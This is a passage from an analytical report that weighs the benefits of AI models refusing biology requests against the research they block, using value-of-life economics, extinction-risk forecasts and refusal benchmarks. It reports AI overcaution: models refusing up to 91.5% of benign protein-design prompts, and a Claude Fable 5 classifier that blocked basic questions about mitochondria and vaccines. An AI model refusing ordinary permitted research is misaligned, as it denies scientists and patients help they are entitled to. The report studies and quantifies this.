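The fourth company refuses just as the first did but removes five times as much risk, because the people it turns away have no other company to ask. A company that calculates s while its competitors still answer will find that refusing achieves little. If all four reason this way, none will refuse, even though a rule binding all of them would remove all of the added risk.

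Marshall and colleagues want developers to agree on a minimum set of requests that every model declines, to stop people from trying different models until one complies. No such agreement binds the industry. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), companies' safety frameworks are voluntary and differ in their risk thresholds, how often the companies test their models, and what they commit to do when a model crosses a threshold. Marshall and colleagues acknowledge that if every company used the same approach, every model could miss the same dangerous requests.

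The case against one company refusing when others do not is that blocked users will go elsewhere, so the company gives up useful research for almost no safety. A similar argument supports publishing weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) holds that an open model adds minimal risk if it only replicates abilities that are already cheap and accessible elsewhere. But an ability is not readily accessible if the leading closed models have it and refuse to use it. A developer who compared only capability scores would miss that an open model equal to those models in ability could add nearly all the risk that their refusals had removed.

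*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) also warns that if each release is judged against what is already available, the baseline shifts with every release, so each model can look like a small addition while the total risk rises undetected. Once one developer has released a permissive model, every later developer can cite it to argue that their own adds little risk.

Defenders of unilateral refusal reply that it delays the danger. How much this reduces risk depends on how fast the danger is growing. Suppose every closed model refused perfectly, everyone they blocked moved to open models four months behind, and the risk that AI adds doubled each year. That added risk would then be at its level from four months earlier, which is 21% lower. With a seven-month gap, it would be 33% lower (our arithmetic). These reductions are meaningful, but much smaller than one might expect from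 the refusal rates of the best closed models.

The delay is worth more if others use it to prepare. In *The time window before biological AI spreads*, Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings (2026) use the term "embargo window" for the period between a developer's discovery of a worrying ability and its wide availability. In their main example, from cybersecurity, Anthropic withheld its Claude Mythos Preview model from general release and gave it to about 50 partners. The company says these partners found more than 10,000 serious software flaws, which could then be fixed. In biology, the equivalent work would include improving DNA screening, validating diagnostic tests and preparing treatments.

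They caution that a pause "matters only if it can be used to fix problems during it". Biological defences take longer to improve than software. The White House's voluntary programme for testing models before release allows up to 30 days. They consider this a poor guide to what biology needs, and say that just assessing a model's biological risks may take weeks or months. A four-month lead might be enough to update a screening system, but probably not to develop and manufacture a vaccine. Refusals in a released model can provide the same kind of extra time as a delayed release, if somebody outside the company knows what to prepare for.

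The other reply is that the first company to refuse makes it easier for others to follow, so its influence on them should count as part of the benefit. In the example with four companies, if the first company's decision raised the chance of the other three joining from zero to 10%, its expected effect would rise from 12.5% to 21% of the added risk (our arithmetic). BioTIER gives this argument some support. Google's models went from refusing about a tenth of the dangerous prompts in one generation to about half in the next, and OpenAI's newer models refuse much more than its older ones. But the companies may have been responding to more capable models or new European rules rather than to a competitor's example, and two of the three models whose refusal rates changed between the spring and July tests became more permissive.

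Even if every closed-model company followed the same norm on refusals, it would not cover developers that publish their weights, because users can remove the refusals from those models. A common rule on refusals would also need a rule on open releases. The survey's respondents judged that a hypothetical AI measure with both rules, together with DNA screening, could bring the risk back near its baseline.

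## Putting a money value on deaths

The value of a statistical life (VSL) supplies V, the money value of one death avoided, in the cost-benefit inequality. Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $875 to cut their own risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. On average, one fewer of them would die, and together they would pay $8.75 million. Dividing one person's payment by the cut in that person's risk gives the same figure:

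**VSL = $875 ÷ (1 ÷ 10,000) = $8.75 million**

The US Environmental Protection Agency's guide *Mortality Risk Valuation* explains that the value of a statistical life is not what anyone would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular person. The agency once proposed renaming it the "value of mortality risk reduction" to avoid that misunderstanding.

Economists estimate the money value of preventing a death from people's choices and from surveys. Dangerous jobs tend to pay more than similar safe ones, and the extra pay per unit of risk indicates how much money workers want in return for danger. Purchases of safer cars, bike helmets and smoke detectors provide similar evidence. Wage studies work only if workers know the risks and could take another job. Surveys have a different weakness, which is that people don't have to pay what they say they would. Hubbell and Krupnick (2026), in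 *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, count hundreds of studies published over about five decades.

Governments use the VSL to judge whether a safety rule is worth its cost. For example, when EPA tightened its limit on fine particles in the air in 2024, it estimated that the rule would prevent up to 4,500 premature deaths in 2032 and produce up to $46 billion in net health benefits.

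### American values in 2026

The United States has no single official value of a statistical life (VSL). The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the rules for regulatory analysis in Circular A-4. OMB revised the circular in 2023, then rescinded the revision in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 version, as *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* records. According to the Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize “Statistical Lives” Expected to Be Saved By Regulations*, the 2003 version mentions estimates from $1 million to $10 million, recommends no particular value and says the VSL should not vary with age.

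The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) uses a central value of $14.1 million per statistical life for risks in 2026. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) also gives a low value of $6.6 million and a high value of $21.5 million. HHS started from a $9 million estimate for 2013 and raised it by about 55% for inflation and growth in real incomes. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives almost the same value, $14.2 million, which has been in effect since March 2026. The Environmental Protection Agency's default is $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, which its analysts update to the year of each study.

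In January 2026, EPA stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of cutting fine particles and ozone. The agency said its past practice often gave the public "false precision and confidence", as quoted in Harvard EELP's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026). Hubbell and Krupnick reply that EPA had published ranges alongside its central estimates for decades, that the costs of regulation are also uncertain, and that leaving out deaths favours rules that are too weak. Both arguments apply to AI. False precision is a more serious concern there, because estimates of deaths from AI misuse are far less certain than those for air pollution. But a company that counted only the costs of refusing would in effect be valuing the deaths at zero.

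An epidemic might kill mostly old people or mostly young ones, so it matters whether the value depends on age. In 2024, the Consumer Product Safety Commission adopted a value of $26 million for children, twice the adult figure, to test how sensitive its results were. It withdrew that guidance in February 2026. In its Federal Register notice (2026), the agency objected that the evidence came from only four surveys, that the value would halve on a person's eighteenth birthday, and that the agency might appear to be inflating the benefits of its rules.

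Analysts can also account for age by counting the years of life lost. HHS values each year at $611,000 when it discounts future years at 3%. Victims of past epidemics lost about 30 years of life on average, according to one of Righetti's sources. At that value and discount rate, 30 years are worth about $12 million (our arithmetic), not far below the $14.1 million for a whole life.

### From deaths to dollars

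Righetti valued the 12,000 deaths a year that AI adds in his coaching scenario at $8.75 million each, for a total of $105 billion a year, which he rounded to $100 billion. The 50,000 deaths added in his discovery scenario come to about $440 billion. He took a value of a statistical life (VSL) of about $7 million in 2020 prices from the Federal Emergency Management Agency's *Standard Economic Value Methodology Report* (2022) and adjusted it for inflation. FEMA wrote the report for its own grant programmes and does not endorse other uses. At the current HHS value, the 12,000 deaths would come to $169 billion a year (our arithmetic).

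These are expected losses per year. Righetti also calculates what one average epidemic would cost if it happened, adding $0.57 million of lost economic output for each death:

**2.5 million deaths × ($8.75 million + $0.57 million) = about $23 trillion**

The value placed on the deaths makes up 94% of the total (our arithmetic) and is not money that anyone would actually lose. The rest is lost output of $1.43 trillion, or 1.3% of a year's world production. The total excludes illness among survivors and lost schooling.

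The figure of $0.57 million per death comes from a study relating past epidemics to economic output. It estimates that output falls by about 2.1% when an epidemic kills about one person in 1,000 worldwide in a year. Righetti assumed that the loss lasts two years and divided the total by the number of deaths. A fixed amount per death is only an approximation. Another study he cites puts the first-year loss at 0.8% of output for an epidemic with 1.4 million deaths and 10.5% for one with 142 million, which makes the loss per death in the deadlier epidemic only about an eighth as large (our arithmetic).

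Multiplying $23 trillion by the 0.9-percentage-point rise in yearly probability gives $210 billion a year, twice Righetti's $105 billion. The two figures differ because, again, medians are mixed with means. If we use the mean increase fitted earlier, 50,000 to 70,000 deaths a year, the annual loss would be $440 billion to $610 billion (our arithmetic).

Righetti calls the choice of VSL a normative assumption and lists several alternatives in an appendix. We applied each alternative, and the current HHS value, to both of his calculations to get the dollar totals in the table.

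| Value per death | Basis | 12,000 deaths a year | One epidemic, including lost output |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.3 million | VSL scaled to income in each country | $16 billion | $4.7 trillion |
| $1.5 million | 30 years of life, each worth four times average world consumption | $18 billion | $5.2 trillion |
| $3 million | 30 years of life at $100,000 each, for everyone | $36 billion | $8.9 trillion |
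| $7 million | Average across American studies | $84 billion | $18.9 trillion |
| $8.75 million | US government values, as Righetti adjusted them | $105 billion | $23.3 trillion |
| $14.1 million | HHS value for 2026 | $169 billion | $36.7 trillion |

The appendix also gives a total of $9 trillion for the same epidemic, in a passage where the recommended value is $8.75 million per death. That total fits the $3 million value once lost output is added. The heading above the passage still reads "$3M per death", and a table below it marks the $3 million option as preferred. We infer that Righetti probably switched to the higher value in a later draft and missed these places.

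The value assigned to each death can reverse a conclusion. Righetti finds that the coaching scenario reaches $100 billion, the figure he gives for "severe harm" in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous abilities. With 12,000 deaths a year, the total reaches $100 billion only if each death is valued at $8.33 million or more. With a mean increase of 50,000 deaths, the total would be $150 billion at $3 million per death, but $65 billion at $1.3 million (our arithmetic).

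### Rich and poor countries

Most of the variation in the table comes from income. Robinson, Hammitt and O'Keeffe (2019), in *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions in Global Benefit-Cost Analysis*, describe the VSL as people's willingness to exchange income for lower risk, and people with lower incomes have less to exchange. OECD's *Mortality Risk Valuation in Policy Assessment*, a review of studies from 49 countries, puts the average VSL at about $1 million in low- and middle-income countries and $7.1 million to $8.5 million in richer ones. Robinson and colleagues caution that researchers know less about how people in poorer countries value lower risk.

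Applying an American value per death to the whole world gives implausible results for poor countries. Suppose AI adds one percentage point to the annual chance of an epidemic that kills 2.5 million people. That is 25,000 expected deaths a year, or an annual risk of about 3 in a million per person. At $8.75 million per death, removing the risk is worth $219 billion a year, or about $27 per person. In high-income countries, where economic output averages about $54,500 per person, $27 is 0.05% of a year's income. In low-income countries, where it averages $920, $27 is almost 3%, or eleven days' income (our arithmetic). Few people that poor would spend that much to remove such a small risk when the same money could buy food or protect them from malaria.

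The value of a statistical life (VSL) could instead be scaled to income, starting from $8.75 million in high-income countries. It would then be about $148,000 in low-income countries, where a person would pay 46 cents a year to remove the risk. The world average would be about $2.2 million, and the total benefit would be $54 billion instead of $219 billion. This method reasonably describes what people can pay, but it is a poor guide to whose deaths matter because it counts one death in a high-income country as much as 59 deaths in a low-income one (our arithmetic). Righetti questions whether international bodies should value richer people's lives more, and the $3 million option in his appendix avoids the problem by giving every year of life the same value.

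Income weighting keeps the scaled values but gives more weight to a poor person's dollar. If well-being rises with the logarithm of income, losing 2% of income is equally bad for everyone, whether that is $20 out of $1,000 or $2,000 out of $100,000. An analyst therefore multiplies each person's dollars by a reference income divided by that person's income. With a reference of $14,000, roughly the world average, the multiplier is about 15 in low-income countries and 0.26 in high-income ones. Applying these weights to the scaled VSLs gives every death the same value, about $2.2 million (our arithmetic).

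The same weights that appear to cut the value of preventing an epidemic by three-quarters also have to apply to the cost of refusing. If that cost falls on companies and scientists in high-income countries, each dollar of it counts as only 26 cents, so preventing a death is again worth $8.75 million of their money. Someone who rejects $8.75 million as too American for a global risk therefore has to consider who bears the cost of refusals. If the lost research would mostly have helped people in poor countries, their losses would be multiplied by 15, and refusing would be harder to justify.

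Righetti considered weighting only the lost output, which past epidemics suggest affects poorer countries slightly more. His rough adjustment of 1.25 would raise the total per death by less than 2% (our arithmetic), and he left it out.

The main objection to such weights is that they mix efficiency with redistribution. Viscusi argues in *Why Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) Social Welfare Function Is Not* that OMB's 2023 guidance shifted policy analysis from the first aim to the second. Under an unweighted test, a policy passes if those who gain could compensate those who lose and still come out ahead. The people who gain from refusals are spread across the world and have no practical way to compensate the scientists who lose, which weakens the case for ignoring who gains and who loses.

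### Many deaths at once

The risk of 3 in a million is small enough for the VSL. EPA's regulations typically change a person's yearly risk of death by up to 1 in 1,000, and the studies behind the VSL concern risks of roughly that size. But the deaths in an epidemic are not independent. If ten million workers each face a separate 1-in-10,000 yearly risk, close to 1,000 of them will die every year. An epidemic with the same expected deaths might kill nobody for a century and then kill 100,000 people at once. A fixed VSL values both risks equally.

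Catastrophe aversion is the view that the second risk is worse. An analyst can include it by raising the value of each death as the toll grows, for example by multiplying that value by (deaths ÷ 1,000) to the power *a*. If *a* is zero, every death counts the same. If *a* is 0.1, each death in an epidemic that kills 2.5 million people counts about 2.2 times as much as one in an accident that kills 1,000 (our arithmetic). The analyst would have to choose *a*, because it can't be estimated from people's choices of jobs and products.

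The decision theorist Ralph Keeney showed in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) that aversion to large death tolls can conflict with fairness. Suppose two people are at risk. One policy will certainly kill a particular one of them, and another gives each an independent 50% chance of dying. Both policies have one expected death. Many people would think the second fairer, but it has a one-in-four chance of killing both people. Someone averse to larger tolls has to choose the first, which singles out a victim.

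A less contested reason to value epidemic deaths more highly is that a severe epidemic also harms the survivors. Hospitals, power stations and the food supply keep running when a worker dies in an accident, but if an epidemic killed or disabled enough of the people who run them, many others could die from the breakdown. An analyst can add these harms directly, as Righetti does with lost output, without deciding whether a large death toll is worse in itself. But estimates based on past epidemics provide little evidence about a collapse of society, because they draw on modern epidemics that didn't cause one.

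Two preferences might also raise the value placed on preventing deaths in an epidemic. EPA believes there is enough evidence that people will pay more to avoid dying of cancer than dying in an accident, partly because of the long illness and dread. Many studies also find that people will pay more for a measure that protects others as well as themselves. However, neither finding gives a number for an epidemic.

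For the largest catastrophes, multiplying deaths by the VSL gives a total larger than people could pay. Eight billion deaths at $8.75 million each come to $70,000 trillion, about 640 years of world output (our arithmetic). Such a total makes sense only when multiplied by a small probability to give an expected value, which then depends on how small that probability is.

### Fat tails

In a fat-tailed distribution, probability falls slowly as outcomes become more extreme, so rare extremes can determine the average. They barely affect the average in a thin-tailed distribution such as the bell curve, where probability falls much faster. Righetti relies on research finding that epidemics follow a Pareto distribution, a common fat-tailed form, except that probability falls faster above about a million deaths.

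Suppose every epidemic kills at least 10,000 people, and the chance that it kills more than *x* is the square root of 10,000 ÷ *x*. Half of all epidemics then kill fewer than 40,000 people, but the mean death toll depends on the largest toll the analyst allows (our arithmetic).

| Largest possible toll | Chance that an epidemic reaches it | Mean deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 3.2% | 0.6 million |
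| 100 million | 1% | 2 million |
| 8 billion | 0.1% | 17.9 million |

Raising the limit on deaths from 10 million to everyone alive multiplies the mean by almost 30 and leaves the median unchanged. Without a limit, the mean would be infinite.

The economist Martin Weitzman made a stronger argument in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). With limited data, he argued, we cannot know how widely outcomes are spread, and allowing for that ignorance turns even a bell curve into a fat-tailed distribution. Standard economic models also assume that the value of an extra unit of consumption rises without limit as a society's consumption approaches zero. If that value rises faster than the probability of ruin falls, the expected benefit of guaranteeing the future a little more consumption is infinite, and society should be willing to give up almost everything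 to get it.

Weitzman did not recommend doing so. He made the result finite by limiting how bad the worst outcome could be, using a quantity he compared to the VSL, and found that the result depended heavily on that limit. He concluded that a cost-benefit analysis of a potential catastrophe may depend mainly on assumptions about extremes nobody has observed.

William Nordhaus replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the infinite result holds only in the special case where the tail is fat enough and society places unlimited value on avoiding ruin. People do not behave as if the second condition were true, since they accept small chances of disaster for ordinary benefits. A society that took the theorem literally would also have to put unlimited resources into preventing every catastrophe it could imagine, including asteroid strikes, and could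 not use the theorem to decide which to address first.

Robert Pindyck argued in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2011) that the tail's shape matters less than Weitzman suggested. If the value of avoiding ruin has a limit, a fat tail doesn't guarantee a large willingness to pay, and a thin-tailed risk can justify heavy spending if its ordinary outcomes are bad enough. Ian Martin and Pindyck showed in *Averting Catastrophes* (2015) that a society facing several catastrophes cannot evaluate each one alone. Paying to avert one leaves less to spend on the others, so a project that passes a cost-benefit test by itself may not belong in the best set of projects.

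These replies remove the infinity, which could not arise from counting deaths at a fixed value anyway, because an epidemic cannot kill more people than exist. Weitzman's more modest conclusion still holds. Every figure in the invented example is finite, yet the value of preventing an epidemic varies by a factor of almost 30 depending on the maximum death toll assumed, compared with a factor of 11 between the lowest and highest values per death in the earlier table.

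### Extinction

A small chance of extinction can outweigh everything else in the sum. If one epidemic in 3,200 killed all eight billion people, this alone would add 2.5 million deaths to the average (our arithmetic), as many as Righetti assumes for an average epidemic. Neither the historical record nor any laboratory trial could show whether the chance is one in 3,200 or one in 32,000.

Forecasts differ by more than that. In the 2022 tournament, the median probability of near-extinction from an engineered pathogen by 2100 was 0.01% among superforecasters and 1% among biorisk experts. Spread evenly over 78 years, these forecasts imply about 10,000 and a million expected deaths a year, respectively. At $8.75 million per death, removing the risk would be worth about $11 per person a year using the superforecasters' median and $1,120 using the experts' (our arithmetic). The higher figure exceeds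 the average income in low-income countries. Only part of either amount could count as a benefit of refusing, because the forecasts include risk that exists without AI.

All these figures exclude future generations. The VSL cannot measure their interests because it is based on what living people would pay to reduce their own risk. An analyst who wants to include future generations has to decide whether it is a loss when someone is never born, and whether a life in the distant future counts as much as one today.

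The second choice alone can change the answer enormously. About 130 million people are born each year. If that continued for 10,000 years, extinction now would prevent 1.3 trillion lives, more than 160 times the number of people alive. If one epidemic in about 520,000 caused extinction, the expected loss of future lives per epidemic would then equal the 2.5 million deaths in an average epidemic. If the analyst instead discounted future lives at 3% a year, one of the rates HHS uses, all future births would count as about 4.3 billion lives, roughly half the number of people alive today (our arithmetic). Economists discount future money because it can earn a return and because later generations will probably be richer. Neither reason clearly applies to lives, and many philosophers reject valuing a life less only because it comes later.

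Some writers treat the expected cost of extinction as decisive without estimating it. The forum post *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026) asserts that short-term medical progress does not outweigh the risk of extinction, but gives no probability for that risk and no value for the progress. If the expected cost of extinction is large enough, the conclusion holds whatever the progress is worth, but estimating that cost requires a probability. The post's reasoning is that nobody can yet make a pathogen capable of killing everyone, and that faster science will eventually make it possible. One commenter replied that this assumes AI speeds up biological research but not the means of managing its dangers.

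Refusals by AI models may slow defensive work as well as attackers. If extinction accounts for most of the estimated harm, both effects are enormous, and the decision depends on which of two tiny probabilities is larger. Suppose refusing lowers the yearly chance of extinction by one in a million by stopping attackers, and raises it by half of one in a million by slowing defences. Counting only people now alive, refusing would avoid a net 4,000 expected deaths a year. If the second effect were two in a million, refusing would cause a net 8,000 expected deaths a year (our arithmetic). Placing a higher value on each death, or counting future generations, would make both results larger but would not help determine which is right.

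## Estimating what refusals cost science and medicine

Nobody has published a value for B, the benefit lost because models refuse. An analyst can still build one from parts, as Righetti did with the probability of an epidemic:

**B = R × a × f × u**

| Input | Meaning | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| R | Value of a year's research in the field | An economic model of the returns to science, and research spending |
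| a | Share of that value that depends on AI help | Assumptions about time saved, and a few examples |
| f | Share of that help that models refuse | Refusal benchmarks, on selected tasks |
| u | Share of the refused help that researchers do not recover by other means | Almost none |

Each share is a fraction of what remains after the earlier shares are applied. If AI helps biologists mostly with writing and coding, f has to be the refusal rate for those tasks, not the rate for questions about dangerous viruses.

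### What a year of science is worth

*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Matt Clancy, 2024) is the fullest attempt to weigh research against the biological danger it may bring. Clancy, then a research fellow at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked whether a philanthropist should speed up science if doing so also gives terrorists engineered viruses sooner. He compared the world as it is with one in which all science stops for a year. In the second world, people are slightly poorer and die slightly younger, but the period in which small groups can engineer pandemics begins a year later.

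He estimates that a year of science raises later incomes by 0.25% and accounts for about 56% of a year's gain in life expectancy. He assumes both benefits arrive slowly, allowing 20 years for a discovery to become a technology and another 54 for the technology to reach the average person. An engineered virus, by contrast, could spread worldwide in weeks or months. He also discounts later benefits by 2% a year to account for the chance that the world changes so much that past trends no longer hold.

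Clancy introduces the trade-off with a parent who can stop science for a year and cares about one child and one grandchild. If science continues, the child lives through one more dangerous year, with an added chance *d* of dying. If the child dies, the grandchild is never born, so the expected loss is 2*d* lifetimes. Only the grandchild lives late enough to benefit from the extra year of science. Clancy values a year of life at 2 + ln(income ÷ today's income), so a 0.25% rise in income raises that value by 0.125%. Better health adds another 0.261%. Continuing science breaks even when 2*d* equals the sum of these gains, which makes *d* about 0.2% a year.

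The full model bases its estimate of the danger on forecasts from the 2022 forecasting tournament. Clancy raised these forecasts to allow for the chance that AI or some other catastrophe transforms the world first. He assumed that a pandemic killing between 1% and 10% of humanity would kill 2% on average, and that a worse one short of extinction would kill 20%. After subtracting existing risk, he estimated that the dangerous period, beginning around 2038, would raise each person's yearly chance of dying by 0.0021 percentage points using the superforecasters' forecasts and 0.0385 points using the experts'. In a population of eight billion, that is about 170,000 and 3.1 million expected deaths a year, respectively (our arithmetic).

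The table shows how many times more good the average dollar spent on science does than a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year.

| Added danger | Simple health model | Realistic health model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 331 | 69 |
| Superforecasters' figures | 326 | 68 |
| Experts' figures | 239 | 48 |
| Added yearly chance of death at which science breaks even | 0.15% | 0.13% |

In the simple model, the population grows forever and people who are never born count as a loss. In the realistic one, which Clancy prefers, the number of births is fixed and health gains shrink over time. The choice of model changes the return about fivefold, far more than the choice of forecasters does. In both models, even the experts' estimate of the danger is less than a third of the break-even value. At the simple model's break-even value, engineered pandemics would kill about one and a half times as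 many people every year as Covid-19 did in 2021.

The answer is much less certain when the risk of extinction is included. Clancy reads the forecasts as implying a yearly chance of 1 in 625,000 (superforecasters) or 1 in 4,375 (experts) that an engineered pandemic ends civilisation once the dangerous period begins. The risk at which science stops being worthwhile depends on the value of the future that would be lost, which he measures in years of the present world's total welfare. We rearranged his formula to find that risk for several values of the future, using the superforecasters' figure for other deaths.

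| Value of the future, in years of present world welfare | Break-even extinction risk, realistic health model | Break-even extinction risk, simple health model |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 3,200 a year | 1 in 640 a year |
| 1,000 | 1 in 33,000 | 1 in 6,800 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 330,000 | 1 in 69,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 3.3 million | 1 in 690,000 |

In the realistic model, stopping science is better if the future is worth more than 95 years of present welfare using the experts' forecasts, or more than about 19,000 years using the superforecasters'. A future like the present, but 1% richer each year, is worth 95 years to someone who discounts it at 1.4% a year and 19,000 years to someone who discounts it at 0.05%. Many people who care about later generations would choose a rate between the two, so for them the conclusion depends on which forecasters they believe.

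Clancy gives the superforecasters a three-in-four chance of being closer to the truth. Participants who best predicted other people's forecasts tended to give lower risks of extinction. Those most worried about AI also rated natural disasters such as asteroid strikes 14 times as likely as the least worried did, which suggests they are pessimistic in general. In an earlier study, experts' mid-range forecasts added up to 2.75 biological attacks over a decade in which there was apparently one. Clancy admits that there is little evidence on track records.

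He estimates about a 6% chance that faster science is not worth its extinction risk, and recommends separate policies for speeding up science and reducing risk. That advice is hard to apply to refusals, because a refusal is a single policy that affects both.

### Adapting the model to refusals

Clancy's pause closes every laboratory in the world for a year, while a refusal deprives one researcher of part of one tool, so the inputs a, f and u scale the loss down. Multiplying by them assumes that losing 1% of a year's research loses 1% of its value. If the refused work were more valuable than average, the resulting estimate would be too low.

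R also has to exclude any deduction for the danger. In Clancy's model, science itself creates the danger, so the returns of 68 and 48 are already reduced to account for it. The cost-benefit inequality counts deaths from misuse on its left-hand side, so using either figure for R would count them twice. The appropriate starting point is therefore 69, the return with no added danger.

Clancy's results imply that the world spends about $360 billion a year on the science he is valuing, and that a year of it is worth about $25 trillion (our arithmetic). He measures value in dollars received by someone who earns $50,000. In that unit, a year of healthy life is worth $100,000, so the 30 years that a typical epidemic victim loses are worth $3 million. Righetti's appendix includes that figure as an alternative, but his main value is $8.75 million. Anyone who uses $8.75 million for epidemic deaths also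 has to value the lives that research saves at nearly three times Clancy's figure.

R depends heavily on the discount rate because the benefits come so late. At 2% a year, a benefit 74 years away counts 22% as much as one today. Clancy's 2% includes a 1.6% yearly chance of transformative AI, based on opinions from 2023 or earlier, and progress since then makes a higher figure easy to defend. At 5% a year, the same benefit would count 2% as much, and R would be less than a tenth as large (our arithmetic). AI could also bring discoveries into use sooner, which would raise R.

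One of Clancy's variants treats AI as the source of the danger. If the scientific literature already contains the knowledge that attackers need, and AI will eventually make it usable, then pausing science would not delay the danger, and science is worth having at any level of risk. Restricting the AI could still prevent attacks, so someone can consistently favour both faster science and stricter refusals.

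### How much research depends on AI

One way to set a is through the time AI saves. If scientists work 40 hours a week and AI saves them seven, which they spend on more research, they do 47 hours' worth of work, and AI accounts for 15% of it (our arithmetic).

Even if the seven hours are right, that is probably too high an estimate of a, because saving time on one stage of research does not speed up the rest. Scientists who form hypotheses faster than they can test them just get a longer backlog. Drug development has further delays that better science cannot remove. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, which describes early-stage work, says that much of the remaining work has more to do with policy and operations than with scientific ability.

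Counting hours saved can also understate the benefit, because it leaves out work nobody would have attempted without AI. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) cites an automated laboratory, run by GPT-5, that tested more than 36,000 reaction mixtures and cut the cost of one method of making proteins by 40%. People only prepared the materials and handled supplies.

Hours saved also leave out the help that models refuse to give. If models had refused a fifth of scientists' requests, and those requests were as useful as the rest, the loss would equal a quarter of the hours saved, or about 1.75 hours a week (our arithmetic).

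### How often models refuse legitimate work

Two benchmarks give refusal rates for legitimate biology. In BioSecBench-Refusal, described earlier, Wintermute and colleagues found refusal rates of 7% to 74% on routine tasks. These tasks are based on published research, so refusing one applies a stricter standard than the journal did. One task asks for small proteins that bind to a snake toxin, which resembles work on antivenoms. In LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, Patrick Boyle, a bioengineer who helped create the benchmark, describes his daily experience of using frontier AI in May 2026 as "one of frustration".

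RefusalBench tests whether models' refusals depend on the task or on its subject. Weidener and colleagues wrote 47 protein-design tasks in three versions each. The benign version concerns a human protein with no security flags, the borderline version a protein from a more hazardous organism, and the dual-use version a toxin or a protein from a tightly controlled organism. They ran the 141 prompts five times on each of 19 models. The models' overall refusal rates, which combine the three versions, ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. The benign column in the table, which shows six of the models, is the most relevant to B.

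| Model | Benign | Borderline | Dual-use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% |
| 18 models combined (without Nemotron 3 Super 120B) | 20.0% | 33.6% | 41.8% |

Thirteen of the 19 models refused fewer than 7% of the benign prompts. One of them, Grok 4.20, also refused most of the dual-use prompts, so a model can refuse hazardous work without refusing harmless work. Telling the two apart was easier here than in BioSecBench-Refusal, where the hazard was hidden in a data file, because these prompts openly named the protein and the organism.

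The refusal rate on benign prompts in RefusalBench more than doubled between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Opus 4.6 already refused every dual-use prompt, so on this test the change blocked more benign prompts and could not block any more dual-use ones. The change may also have helped protect against jailbreaks, which RefusalBench did not test. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the safety margin in the company's cybersecurity classifiers serves as a buffer against jailbreaks, because a user who gets slightly past the filter reaches only harmless material.

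Both benchmarks' published rates are too high to use directly as f, because their tasks concentrate on subjects likely to trigger a filter, whereas much of a biologist's use of AI is editing text, fixing code or summarising papers. The rates are also too high because a simple average over models gives a rarely used model the same weight as a popular one.

Two other factors make these estimates too low. First, in roughly another 18% of the benign trials in RefusalBench, the model helped only partly or changed the task. Second, when an AI agent works through many steps, one refusal can end the whole job. If each of ten steps had a 5% chance of refusal, about 40% of jobs would fail (our arithmetic). Weidener and colleagues cite a separate test of protein design by agents in which three of six leading models refused every task.

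### The Fable 5 blocks

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with almost all biology blocked. By the next day, articles such as The News International's *Why Anthropic’s Mythos-class Claude Fable 5 refuses to answer basic biology questions* (2026) were covering the blocks. According to Silicon Canals, journalists at The Verge and Business Insider found that the classifier diverted questions about mRNA vaccines, basic cancer mechanisms and what mitochondria are.

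Silicon Canals also reported that a public-health researcher at the Institute for Disease Modeling, part of the Gates Foundation, said the classifier was triggering on practically the first turn of new sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. This one secondhand account is credible, given how broad the filter was, but it does not show how many public-health researchers had the same trouble or how much work they lost.

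Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from all users on June 12, when the US government imposed export controls over a cybersecurity concern, and restored it on July 1. By our calculation, the broad biology filter was therefore in use for only about 40 days before the August 7 update. In the weeks before that update, Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, describing harmless uses in detail, and asked internal and outside experts for comments. It then retrained the classifier on new examples.

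How much biologists lost during those 40 days depends on what would have happened otherwise. If Anthropic had held Fable 5 back while it improved the filter, biologists wouldn't have had the model either, so by that comparison they lost nothing from the blocks and everyone else gained. Compared with a launch using the August filter, they did lose something, but a less capable model answered many of the diverted questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic's own apps automatically passed these questions to Opus 4.8, while other flagged requests could be refused outright.

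Opus 4.8 can presumably explain mitochondria as well as Fable 5 can, so the blocks that people mocked most were probably among the least harmful. Opus 4.8 can presumably also answer many patients' questions about symptoms or test results as well as Fable 5 can, although a wrong or missing answer could matter much more to a patient than to a student. The Next Web says some users reported sessions that stopped in the middle of a task, which would have done more harm than a slightly weaker answer.

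The August update cut the number of diverted requests by 85%, but the value lost did not necessarily fall by the same proportion. The restored requests were mainly about everyday health, education and clinical work. Anthropic said that Fable 5 was still not usable for professional biology research or drug development, where a more capable model is likely to add the most value. The research part of B may therefore have fallen by much less than 85%.

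### Whom trusted access reaches

Trusted access lowers B by restoring help to some of the blocked researchers. Since B depends on the value of research rather than the number of people, approving a few thousand productive laboratories could lower it more than unblocking millions of simple questions. If vetted users did 60% of the affected research and regained 90% of the help they had lost, B would fall by 54% (our arithmetic).

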